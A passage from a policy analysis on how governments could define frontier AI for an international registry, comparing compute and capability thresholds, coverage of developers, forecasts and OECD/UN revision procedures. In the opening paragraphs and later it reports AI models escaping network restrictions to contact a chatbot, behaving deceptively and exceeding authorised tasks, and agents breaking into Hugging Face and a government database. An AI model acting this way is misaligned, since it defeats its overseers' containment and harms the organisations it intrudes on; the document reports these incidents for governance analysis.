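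Two more unreleased models caused concern that September. On 20 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a research model in training got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A week later, OpenAI shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks.

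Assuming that all three were above the registry's threshold, the moment of registration would have made this difference:

| Registration required | Internal Model 1 | Model of 20 September | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Listed by June | Listed | Listed |
| Before internal use | Only if testing counts as use | Not yet listed | Only if testing counts as use |
| Before release | Not listed | Not yet listed | Not listed |

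A release-based registry would also give too favourable a picture. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Models that fail to meet such a bar would never appear on the list. OpenAI also describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model at the High level for self-improvement, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier.

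Earlier registration probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in. OpenAI itself connected its agents to the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it, and an official with a registry entry could hardly have made the connection sooner. But the official would have known that the model existed and whom to ask about it.

#### A moment between training and release

Registration before internal use is an obvious compromise, and developers already have some of the information it would require. Infobae reports that before OpenAI widened its internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, it assessed the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment, as does the card for GPT-6.2. But "internal use" normally means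 that staff use the model for their work, so this rule might not have covered Internal Model 1, which was still in training and testing.

A better moment to require an entry might be when a developer first lets a model run code or use other tools, whether in training, testing or daily work. During pre-training, a model has no means of breaking into anything. This rule would have required an entry for Internal Model 1 by June. Outsiders would find it harder to check than the start of a large training run, though, because they can't see when a developer switches the tools on.

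### Secrecy and abandoned experiments

Competitors could learn from a public entry for an unreleased model that a company was working on something large, and perhaps later that it had failed. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can give a government commercially sensitive information at little risk if the government keeps it secure. An international body with many members would find it harder to promise that security. Developers could instead file early notices with their own governments, which would give the registry only a reference number and a date until the model was released. The registry could then count unreleased models without naming them, but other governments would have to trust the count.

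Most experiments are too small to reach a compute threshold, which limits the burden of registering abandoned ones. A hundred runs of 10²³ FLOP use as much compute as one run of 10²⁵, but each reaches only 1% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The burden could be larger for reinforcement learning, which can start from a pre-trained model, as the research models that OpenAI began in May and June presumably did. If the compute used to train the starting model counts towards each experiment's total, ten short experiments on a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would add ten models above the threshold.

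The registry could keep the paperwork manageable by giving the original model one entry, with a line for each branch that uses tools. Leaving the branches out altogether would be risky. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can keep substantial parts of their work away from oversight if they can ignore discarded branches when they add up compute.

It can also be hard to tell whether a developer has abandoned a model. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the company would keep refining the underlying model, possibly for later versions of GPT-6. GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If it was developed from GPT-6.1, OpenAI had abandoned a release date and a name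 but not the model. OpenAI says it quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1, which does not mean it deleted them. An entry should probably stay open as long as the developer keeps the weights, with a short yearly confirmation.

### What a shared definition has to specify

At a minimum, governments would have to agree on five things. The answers in the last column are only examples.

| Item | Question | Possible answer |
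|---|---|---|
| Unit | What gets an entry, and who files it? | The model; its developer files |
| Measure | What do developers measure? | Total training compute, counted under shared rules |
| Value | How much is enough? | More than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Moment | When does the duty begin? | Before the model first runs code or uses tools |
| New entry | When is a changed model a new one? | When it gains 20 per cent on an agreed test, or when a modifier uses over a third of the original compute |

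Two governments that agreed on unit, measure and value could still disagree about when to register GPT-6.1 Astra, if one required it at first tool use and the other at release. They would also need a rule for when a new version gets its own entry. Without that rule, one government could list GPT-6.2 Astra as a new model while the other added it to the existing entry for GPT-6 Astra.

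## Which developers would each definition cover?

Public evidence puts seven of the ten leading developers in the table below above 10²⁵ FLOP, but only one of them, xAI, above 10²⁶. A rule based on a capability index would cover all ten except Mistral. Nearly half of the cells have no answer, mostly because developers rarely disclose their training compute.

| Developer | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue | Within a year of the best | Hiroshima report |
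|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Source and date* | Epoch AI, mid-2025; Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same | The same, plus company revenue | Epoch AI, 1 September 2026 | CAIDP and Brookings, on 2025 reports |
| OpenAI | Yes (GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (161.7) | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10²⁵) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (162.5) | Yes |
| Google | Yes (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (157.1) | Yes |
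| Meta | Yes (Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (155.2) | Unknown |
| xAI | Yes (Grok-3, 4.6 × 10²⁶) | Yes (Grok-3) | Yes | Yes (156.2) | Unknown |
| Mistral | Yes (Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10²⁵) | Unknown | Unknown | No (142.5) | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (155.2) | Unknown |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (157.3) | Unknown |
| Z.ai | Yes (GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10²⁵) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (152.0) | Unknown |
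| Alibaba | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (156.4) | Unknown |
| Fayston Preparatory School | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| MGOIT | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The index column gives each developer's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To qualify under the Frontier Model Forum's rule on 1 September 2026, a model had to score above GPT-5's 150.0, the highest score among models at least a year old.

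In the compute columns, a Yes means that Epoch estimates at least one of the developer's models to be above the threshold and doesn't label that estimate speculative. A No requires evidence about all of a developer's models, so a developer without a Yes is marked Unknown if even one recent model has undisclosed compute. The school and MGOIT, a micro-enterprise, get an inferred No because a training run above the threshold costs millions of dollars and neither has a model in Epoch's data.

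### Why so many cells are unknown

Of the 60 cells, 28 are unknown, 21 of them because developers have not disclosed training compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that the amount of public information limits the database's coverage. Its May 2026 table has no compute figure for most models released that year.

Outsiders know little about how much compute developers such as OpenAI use to train their models. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it labels speculative. At least one of OpenAI's later models has probably passed 10²⁶, but no published figure confirms it. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch's estimate is 1.5 × 10²⁶, with a probable range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so the model could be on either side of California's threshold.

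xAI has a Yes largely because it and its owner, Elon Musk, have talked publicly about their hardware and training times. Competitors that said less remain unknown. If officials compiled a registry from public information alone, they would in effect reward companies for keeping quiet.

Epoch sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores when a developer doesn't disclose it. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

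The other seven unknowns are in the Hiroshima column. The OECD's November article gives the number of reports for 2026 but doesn't list names, and Mistral had pledged to report by May. These cells are much easier to fill because the OECD publishes the reports on its website.

California's $500 million revenue condition doesn't change any cell in the table. xAI meets it because California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, which has billions of dollars in annual sales. Google, Meta and Alibaba also earn far more than $500 million, so only their training compute is in doubt. The condition would matter more for start-ups.

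### Who enters and who leaves

Coverage changes most clearly when the index replaces the 10²⁵ threshold. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are then confirmed as covered, and Mistral no longer is. Mistral's best model in the September edition of the index, Mistral Medium 3.5, is 7.5 points below the cutoff. Mistral Large 4 has no score in that edition, so a later one could change the result.

Both rules cover Z.ai, but for different models. Training GLM-4-Plus took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. GLM-4.7, released in December 2025, took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Yet it scores almost 18 points higher than GPT-4. A registry of models above 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore include GLM-4-Plus but omit the newer and much better GLM-4.7.

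Models with similar capability can differ far more in compute. Epoch's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 86 times its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year later and scores slightly higher, 148.2 against 146.9, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover Grok 4 and miss Kimi K2.5 by a wide margin.

The choice of rule also changes which countries have developers on the list:

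| Rule | Models | Developers | American developers | Chinese developers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP, mid-2025 | 33 | 12 | 7 | 3 | Mistral (France), Aramco (Saudi Arabia) |
| Within a year of the best, 1 September 2026 | 40 | 10 | 6 | 4 | None |
| The same scores against the bar of 11 December 2026 | 19 | 8 | 5 | 3 | None |

The model totals in the table cannot be compared directly because the compute list is more than a year older than the index, and the index scores many versions of the same model separately. The developer counts are more useful. A compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP includes a French company and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, whose Metabrain model took an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Every developer listed under the index rule is American or Chinese.

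The compute list also includes the Chinese companies ByteDance and Huawei. Neither has a model in the September index, so it doesn't show whether they would qualify. Nvidia is on the compute list too, but it would not qualify with its recent score of 143.1 for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

The index rule drops models quickly, as the last row of the table shows. When the bar rises to 155.1 on 11 December, 21 of the 40 models fall below it. Z.ai is left with no listed model unless its newer GLM-5.3, which was missing from the September edition, scores high enough. Meta and DeepSeek each stay above the bar by about a tenth of a point, far less than the margin of error.

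These counts exclude later releases. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points in mid-September, and its *Our latest work* ranks Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest in November. Epoch changed its statistical method that month, so the November scores may not be comparable with September's.

Experts who choose without a numerical rule produce yet another list. In May 2026 Sexton named one frontier model from each of seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 were already available, and both score more than a point above DeepSeek's V4-Pro in the September edition. Sexton's list makes sense as an introduction for American lawmakers, but if a registry used it, Moonshot and Z.ai could reasonably ask why they had been left out.

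### How many models would be on the list?

Epoch counted 24 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, about 30 in April 2025 and 33 by the middle of that year. It couldn't rule out that another 22 had also passed that threshold. Several of the 33 were also borderline. Inflection's developers said that Inflection-2.5 took 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch assumed 10²⁵ instead, because the model outperformed an earlier one that had used that much.

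*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Kumar and Manning, forecasts how many models will pass each threshold. They first project the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that developers will use 40 per cent of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 per cent of training compute went to models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest.

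The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. The first two columns of numbers are running totals, and the last counts only the models released that year.

| End of year | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
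| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

A fixed threshold covers more models each year, while a threshold tied to the largest training run covers about 15 every year. By the end of 2028, roughly one in eleven models above 10²⁵ FLOP would be a new model near the largest scale. Most of the others would be old or comparatively small.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar numbers. It projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, or 10 if investment stalls and 80 if it booms, and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

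Some evidence supports the assumption about growth. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although spending isn't the same as computation. But the forecast also assumes that developers will keep dividing their compute among training runs as they did before 2024. GPT-5 and other reasoning models got better results from smaller runs, so the true count for 2026 may well be lower than 77, though nobody outside the companies can check this without more disclosure.

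Other features of the method make the forecasts too low for some registries. Both forecasts count a base model once, however many versions its developer builds on it. They cover only notable models, a category based on citations, cost, use, performance and historical importance. This restriction matters little near the frontier, but Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2025, and only 156 of them were notable. A registry with a low threshold could therefore have at least twice as many entries as these forecasts suggest.

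### Open-weight models a few months behind

Governments have good reason to want the best open-weight models in the registry, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Epoch estimates that since January 2026 these models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index.

The lag in hacking ability is similar or somewhat longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 in longer simulated attacks, which put it 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. In October, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model, Epoch estimated the gap at 6 to 7 months.

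The American government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

A 12-month window includes models with this lag, but at the recent pace of progress, a model that starts 8 points behind the leader stays on the list for only about five months. A three-month window would usually exclude all open-weight models.

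Compute thresholds do worse. Epoch's estimates for six of the strongest open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026 are all between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |
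| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

A threshold of 10²⁵ would miss all six, and one of 3 × 10²⁴ would include them all. More recent open-weight models may have used more compute. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls it surprising that a model as small as GLM-5.3 could match leading public American ones, and says the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its work. The model's size alone doesn't show whether it is above or below the threshold.

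The lag also gives officials a rough deadline for fixing vulnerable systems. Suppose a closed model with a new hacking ability joins the registry in January. If open-weight developers are 4 to 7 months behind, a downloadable model with the same ability could appear between May and August. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run, and users can easily get around their safeguards.

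Z.ai said in August that it would delay the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A registry that required an entry before release could use such a delay to notify other governments about the model.

Defenders also use these models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because attackers change tactics faster than a hospital can adapt. They disagree about whether developers should release such models at all, a decision that registration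 would leave to developers and national governments.

The Next Web says the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly doesn't cover open-source models so far. A registry that copied the American category could leave out the models that are hardest to control after release.

### Specialised, public and small developers

None of the rules in the coverage table would reliably cover a dangerous biological model unless its developer volunteered to register it. Epoch searched for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none. The capability index can also miss specialised models.

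Epoch's compute list includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo, all on speculative grounds. Governments would probably want to leave video generators out of a registry concerned with hacking or biological weapons, but a compute threshold alone can't exclude them.

#### Universities and public projects

Most public and non-commercial projects are currently far from the frontier. Falcon-180B, from a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi, scored about 14 points below GPT-4 in 2023, even though GPT-4 was then half a year old. INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect, Hugging Face and Arcee AI trained together in 2024, scored 100, lower than many models from 2023.

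A fixed compute threshold could cover such projects anyway as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of computation halves every 2.1 years, a 10²⁵ FLOP training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.6 million in 2026 and $1.9 million in 2028, which a well-funded university could afford. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that three models will exceed 10²⁸ FLOP by 2028, so the university's model would have used less than a thousandth of their compute.

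Registration would be little work for the university if it meant filling in one form. It would be a greater burden if national laws attached security rules or audits to the same threshold, since a research group may have no compliance staff. The university could be spared this burden by a threshold that rises with the largest training runs, or by an exemption for models that score well below the frontier on an agreed test.

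#### Start-ups

The index rule can also burden small companies with preparing registry entries that soon go out of date. The American start-up Thinking Machines released two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, on 15 July 2026. Both scored above the bar, which was then 147.5. On 7 August the bar rose to 150.0, above Inkling's score of 148.7. Inkling-Small scored higher and stayed above the bar for 12 weeks. The company would have had to prepare an entry for each model, and Inkling's would have been current for only 23 days.

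If the entry only changes status, as suggested earlier, the extra work is small. Requiring outside testing for each entry would be burdensome, and the testing could take longer than 23 days.

A revenue threshold would exempt most start-ups, but it would also exclude developers that governments want to know about. If Moonshot earned less than $500 million a year, for instance, a threshold at that level would exclude it, even though its Kimi K3 model scores higher than the best models from Google, Meta and xAI in the September index.

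### A wide or a narrow registry

The open-weight figures are the main argument for a wide registry. Models a few months behind the leaders can still be dangerous, and several of them fall below the thresholds in current laws. Uncertain estimates would also matter less with a wide registry, because an error could leave out only developers much further from the frontier.

Kumar and Manning raise the main objection, that a growing number of models could strain governments and burden too many developers. How serious this is depends on what officials do with each entry. Suppose developers update their entries twice a year, as McKernon and colleagues proposed, and an official needs a day to check each update. The 165 models forecast above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 would take 330 working days a year, or about one and a half full-time staff. The top of the forecast range, 306 models, would require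 about three.

Testing would need a much larger staff. If four specialists spent four weeks on each of the roughly 48 models expected to pass the threshold in 2028, the work would take about 17 full-time staff. That is a lot for the UN, whose budget advisers recommended against adding ten posts to its technology office. An international body could keep a wide list or examine models in detail, but probably not both.

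A narrow registry has other advantages. Officials and the public would know that every entry was important, and fewer governments would have to persuade their own companies to file. With about 15 new models a year, staff could also follow up on missing information. But disputes over who belongs would affect the count more, since one developer out of eight is over 12 per cent of the total.

Kumar and Manning suggest that governments can either hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or cover fewer models. Lighter duties seem better for a registry. Every developer above a low threshold could file a one-page entry, and only those near the current frontier would add test results and safety information. Sexton also wants a definition that officials can update and that is based on capability where possible, but his aim is a law that catches worrying models without slowing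 American development. That aim favours a narrower category than a registry needs.

Developers have asked for different things, mostly without a registry in mind. The Frontier Model Forum's membership rule is fairly broad, Cohere wants thresholds that adjust each year, and the few private-sector respondents to the OECD's survey tended to oppose separate thresholds for open-weight models.

Their commercial interests probably differ as well. A company that sells access to closed models gains if its open-weight competitors have to file the same information, so it may prefer a wide list. A start-up close to the threshold has more reason to want a narrow one, unless it hopes customers will see being listed with OpenAI as a recommendation.

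## How could governments agree on a definition and keep it current?

Governments are most likely to agree on a narrow definition that applies only to registration, with its numbers in an annex that experts can update. Getting the relevant countries to participate is harder. The index rule covered ten developers in September 2026, six American and four Chinese, but the United States opposes global governance of AI and China is not a member of the OECD.

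### The OECD or the UN

The OECD is better equipped than the United Nations to run a registry. It has technical staff who work on AI, and the Hiroshima framework has given it a standard form and contacts at several frontier developers. Its definition of an AI system has also spread into law, since the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use very similar wording. Legislators could add an OECD definition of frontier AI to terms they already know.

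OECD members adopt recommendations by mutual agreement, so a single member can block a definition by voting against it. A member can also abstain, which lets the others adopt the recommendation without it applying to that member. The United States could do either. China, which the OECD calls a key partner, takes part in some of the organisation's work but has no vote. If the United States abstained and China stayed out, an OECD registry could open on time without any of the ten developers having to file in their home countries.

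In the UN General Assembly, every country has one vote and none has a veto. Most questions need a simple majority, while budgets and other important matters need two-thirds. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the UN's scientific panel on AI over American opposition. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. But Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind governments or companies. American opposition could prevent the OECD from agreeing on a definition. The UN could adopt one despite that opposition, but its registry might then have no American entries.

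The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it is unlikely to create a registry.

The UN also has more interests to reconcile. Before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments' top priority was capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions), while most other groups put safety first. A government with no frontier developer may reasonably ask what it would gain from a list of other countries' models.

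Investigators could use a registry to find the right office to call after an incident, once they had identified the model. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Berliner Zeitung reports that Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, said an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. A registry wouldn't settle who pays, but the contact information would be particularly useful to a country with few specialists. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

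The two organisations could share the work, with OECD staff maintaining the definition and the UN opening the registry to every country. The G20 group of large economies, which includes China, set a partial precedent in 2019 when it adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's. A threshold is harder to adopt this way than principles, though. China would probably want its own experts in the drafting group from the start, rather than accept a threshold set by a body it doesn't belong to.

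### What governments said in 2026

At an AI summit in India in February, Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said "we totally reject global governance of AI". But the United States still signed the summit's closing statement along with 85 other countries, Free Malaysia Today reports. The statement made no concrete commitments to regulate AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American signature as a sign that the AI industry approved of the agenda.

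In September, President Trump used his speech to the General Assembly to reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

The Indian statement suggests that the United States might accept a shared definition if using it were voluntary, but the American vote against the UN panel suggests it might not accept even a voluntary one if the UN ran it. The panel only assesses research, yet the American representative called it and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

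#### The September call

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses "capability thresholds" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

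World leaders' call for global oversight of frontier AI models doesn't set any thresholds or specify which capabilities to measure. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that governments would have to negotiate those details.

Its thresholds would also have a different purpose from a registry's. Governments would meet when a model crossed one, so that should happen rarely, whereas a registry might gain more than a dozen entries a year. But governments can't tell that a model has crossed a threshold unless someone knows the model exists and tests it. They could use a registry with a lower threshold to find out which models to test.

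The 22 signatures at launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). By November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, quoted by HeadTopics. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were among the absentees at launch.

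None of the ten developers under the index rule was based in any of the 20 original countries. The signatories still have some influence through their markets, since a developer that sells a very large model in the EU already has to notify the Commission. French President Emmanuel Macron went further in November, arguing that market access should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a separate French initiative, according to dpa-AFX. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed that call.

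#### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged more talks on AI safety (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). A narrow deal on AI incidents followed within days. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

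The two governments can warn each other about an incident without agreeing on what frontier AI is, which probably made the deal easier. They would need something closer to a definition to specify which models' incidents to report. A category both accepted for this purpose would be a strong candidate for a wider registry, although other countries might object to having had no say.

The G20 is another possible forum because it includes both countries and the EU. Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the United Kingdom's coming G20 presidency. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could still block a definition.

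#### Bridgetown and the next meetings

On 23 November at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Gill said beforehand that the framework would help countries build their own safety systems and would not be a treaty or a regulation.

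Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* reports that the summit looked for common principles that states could adapt, so countries could share a definition while keeping different laws. But the closing declaration was a political appeal without firm funding, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for a shared definition.

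A UN meeting is due on 15 December 2026 and the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. The Dialogue's mandate is to let governments and others exchange experience and develop common approaches, according to People Matters' *'Every country has a seat at the table'*. Every government could comment on a draft definition there, though the Dialogue can't impose one. New co-chairs are already planning it, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes, so supporters of a registry would need to approach them soon.

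Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, says that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws instead. This is a good argument against delaying anything until governments agree on a definition, but not against a federated registry that starts with existing laws while talks continue.

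### How governments have revised other definitions

Any definition of frontier AI will need revision, and the procedure affects both the speed and who can prevent it.

| Rule | Change | Time | Who can stop a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition of an AI system | Dropped the condition of human-defined objectives | Four and a half years after adoption | Any member |
| UN arms register | Lowered the artillery limit from 100 to 75 millimetres | 12 years after the register's creation | Any expert in the review group |
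| Chemical weapons schedules | Added Novichok nerve agents | 20 months after the proposal | More than a third of the members voting |
| EU compute threshold | None by May 2026 | Three to six months after the Commission adopts a change | European Parliament or member states |
| California's compute threshold | None so far | Depends on the legislature | Legislature or governor |

#### The UN arms register

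The UN Register of Conventional Arms is a useful comparison because it is voluntary and has technical entry rules. The General Assembly created it in December 1991, after the Gulf War. Each year governments report how many weapons they imported and exported in seven categories, including battle tanks, combat aircraft and warships.

The UN Register of Conventional Arms originally covered artillery only if its calibre was at least 100 millimetres, which left out the 81- and 82-millimetre mortars common in many civil wars. Groups of government experts review the register about every three years and work by consensus. The first three groups left the categories unchanged. In 2003 the experts agreed to lower the limit to 75 millimetres and to add shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, and the General Assembly endorsed their report. Three years later another group lowered the minimum size for warships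 from 750 to 500 tonnes.

The register shows that governments can revise a technical threshold without renegotiating everything else, but its three-year review cycle would be much too slow for AI. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, they would grow 64-fold between reviews.

Revising the arms register's categories didn't keep governments reporting. More than 100 a year took part in the early 2000s, but far fewer did by the late 2010s. An AI registry could still work after a similar decline if the governments that stopped reporting had no frontier developers. Losing one important participant would be much more damaging. China stopped reporting to the arms register in the late 1990s and didn't return until 2007 because the United States had listed its own arms sales to Taiwan, a dispute unrelated to how the register defined weapons.

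#### Faster procedures

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quicker procedure for technical changes. If the OPCW's executive council recommends one, it passes automatically unless a member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference decides, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. A single government can therefore delay a change but can't stop it.

Members first amended the schedules in response to the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England. Governments proposed adding Novichok agents in October 2018, the conference approved new entries in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020.

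The EU's procedure is faster in principle. Once the Commission adopts a new compute threshold, the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The change takes effect if neither objects. But the procedure can't start until the Commission acts, and as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

California requires officials to review its definition every year, but they can't change it themselves. A registry could also require a yearly review but let the reviewers' proposed changes take effect unless enough governments object.

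### Four ways to write the definition

#### One fixed number

Governments could agree that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in the registry. Developers would know whether their models qualified, and officials would have only one number to defend. But this would be the least flexible design. Each government would have reason to insist on the number already in its own law, and changing the number later would mean repeating the original negotiation.

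At the OECD, any member could block the threshold or a later revision. In the UN General Assembly, a majority could adopt either one, but the countries that voted against might not submit entries to the registry. If a revision took as long as the OECD's last change to its definition of an AI system, the compute used in the largest training runs could grow about 500-fold in that time, assuming it grew fourfold a year.

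Governments could reduce the risk of someone blocking an update by writing future increases into the original agreement. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027 that doubled every year would reach 8 × 10²⁵ in 2030 without another vote. The schedule would be a guess, though, and it couldn't respond to a change like the arrival of reasoning models. Alternatively, the threshold could expire every two years unless governments renewed it. That would force them to review it, but it would also let an opponent end the registry by refusing to renew.

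#### A common core with national additions

This design keeps the federated registry and adds one shared category for the international count. Of the designs, it most closely matches what the Bridgetown summit discussed.

If the core covered only models above 10²⁶ FLOP, neither the EU nor California would have to widen its law, because both already cover those models. But on public evidence, it would include only one of the leading developers, xAI. A core starting at 10²⁵ FLOP would be far more useful, but it would require more of the United States, where no current rule uses a compute threshold that low.

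Any OECD member could still block the core definition, but it would have less reason to because it could keep its domestic law. Each government could change its national additions as quickly as it could act, without other countries' approval. Revising the core would take as long as revising a fixed number unless governments gave it a quicker procedure.

#### Tiers

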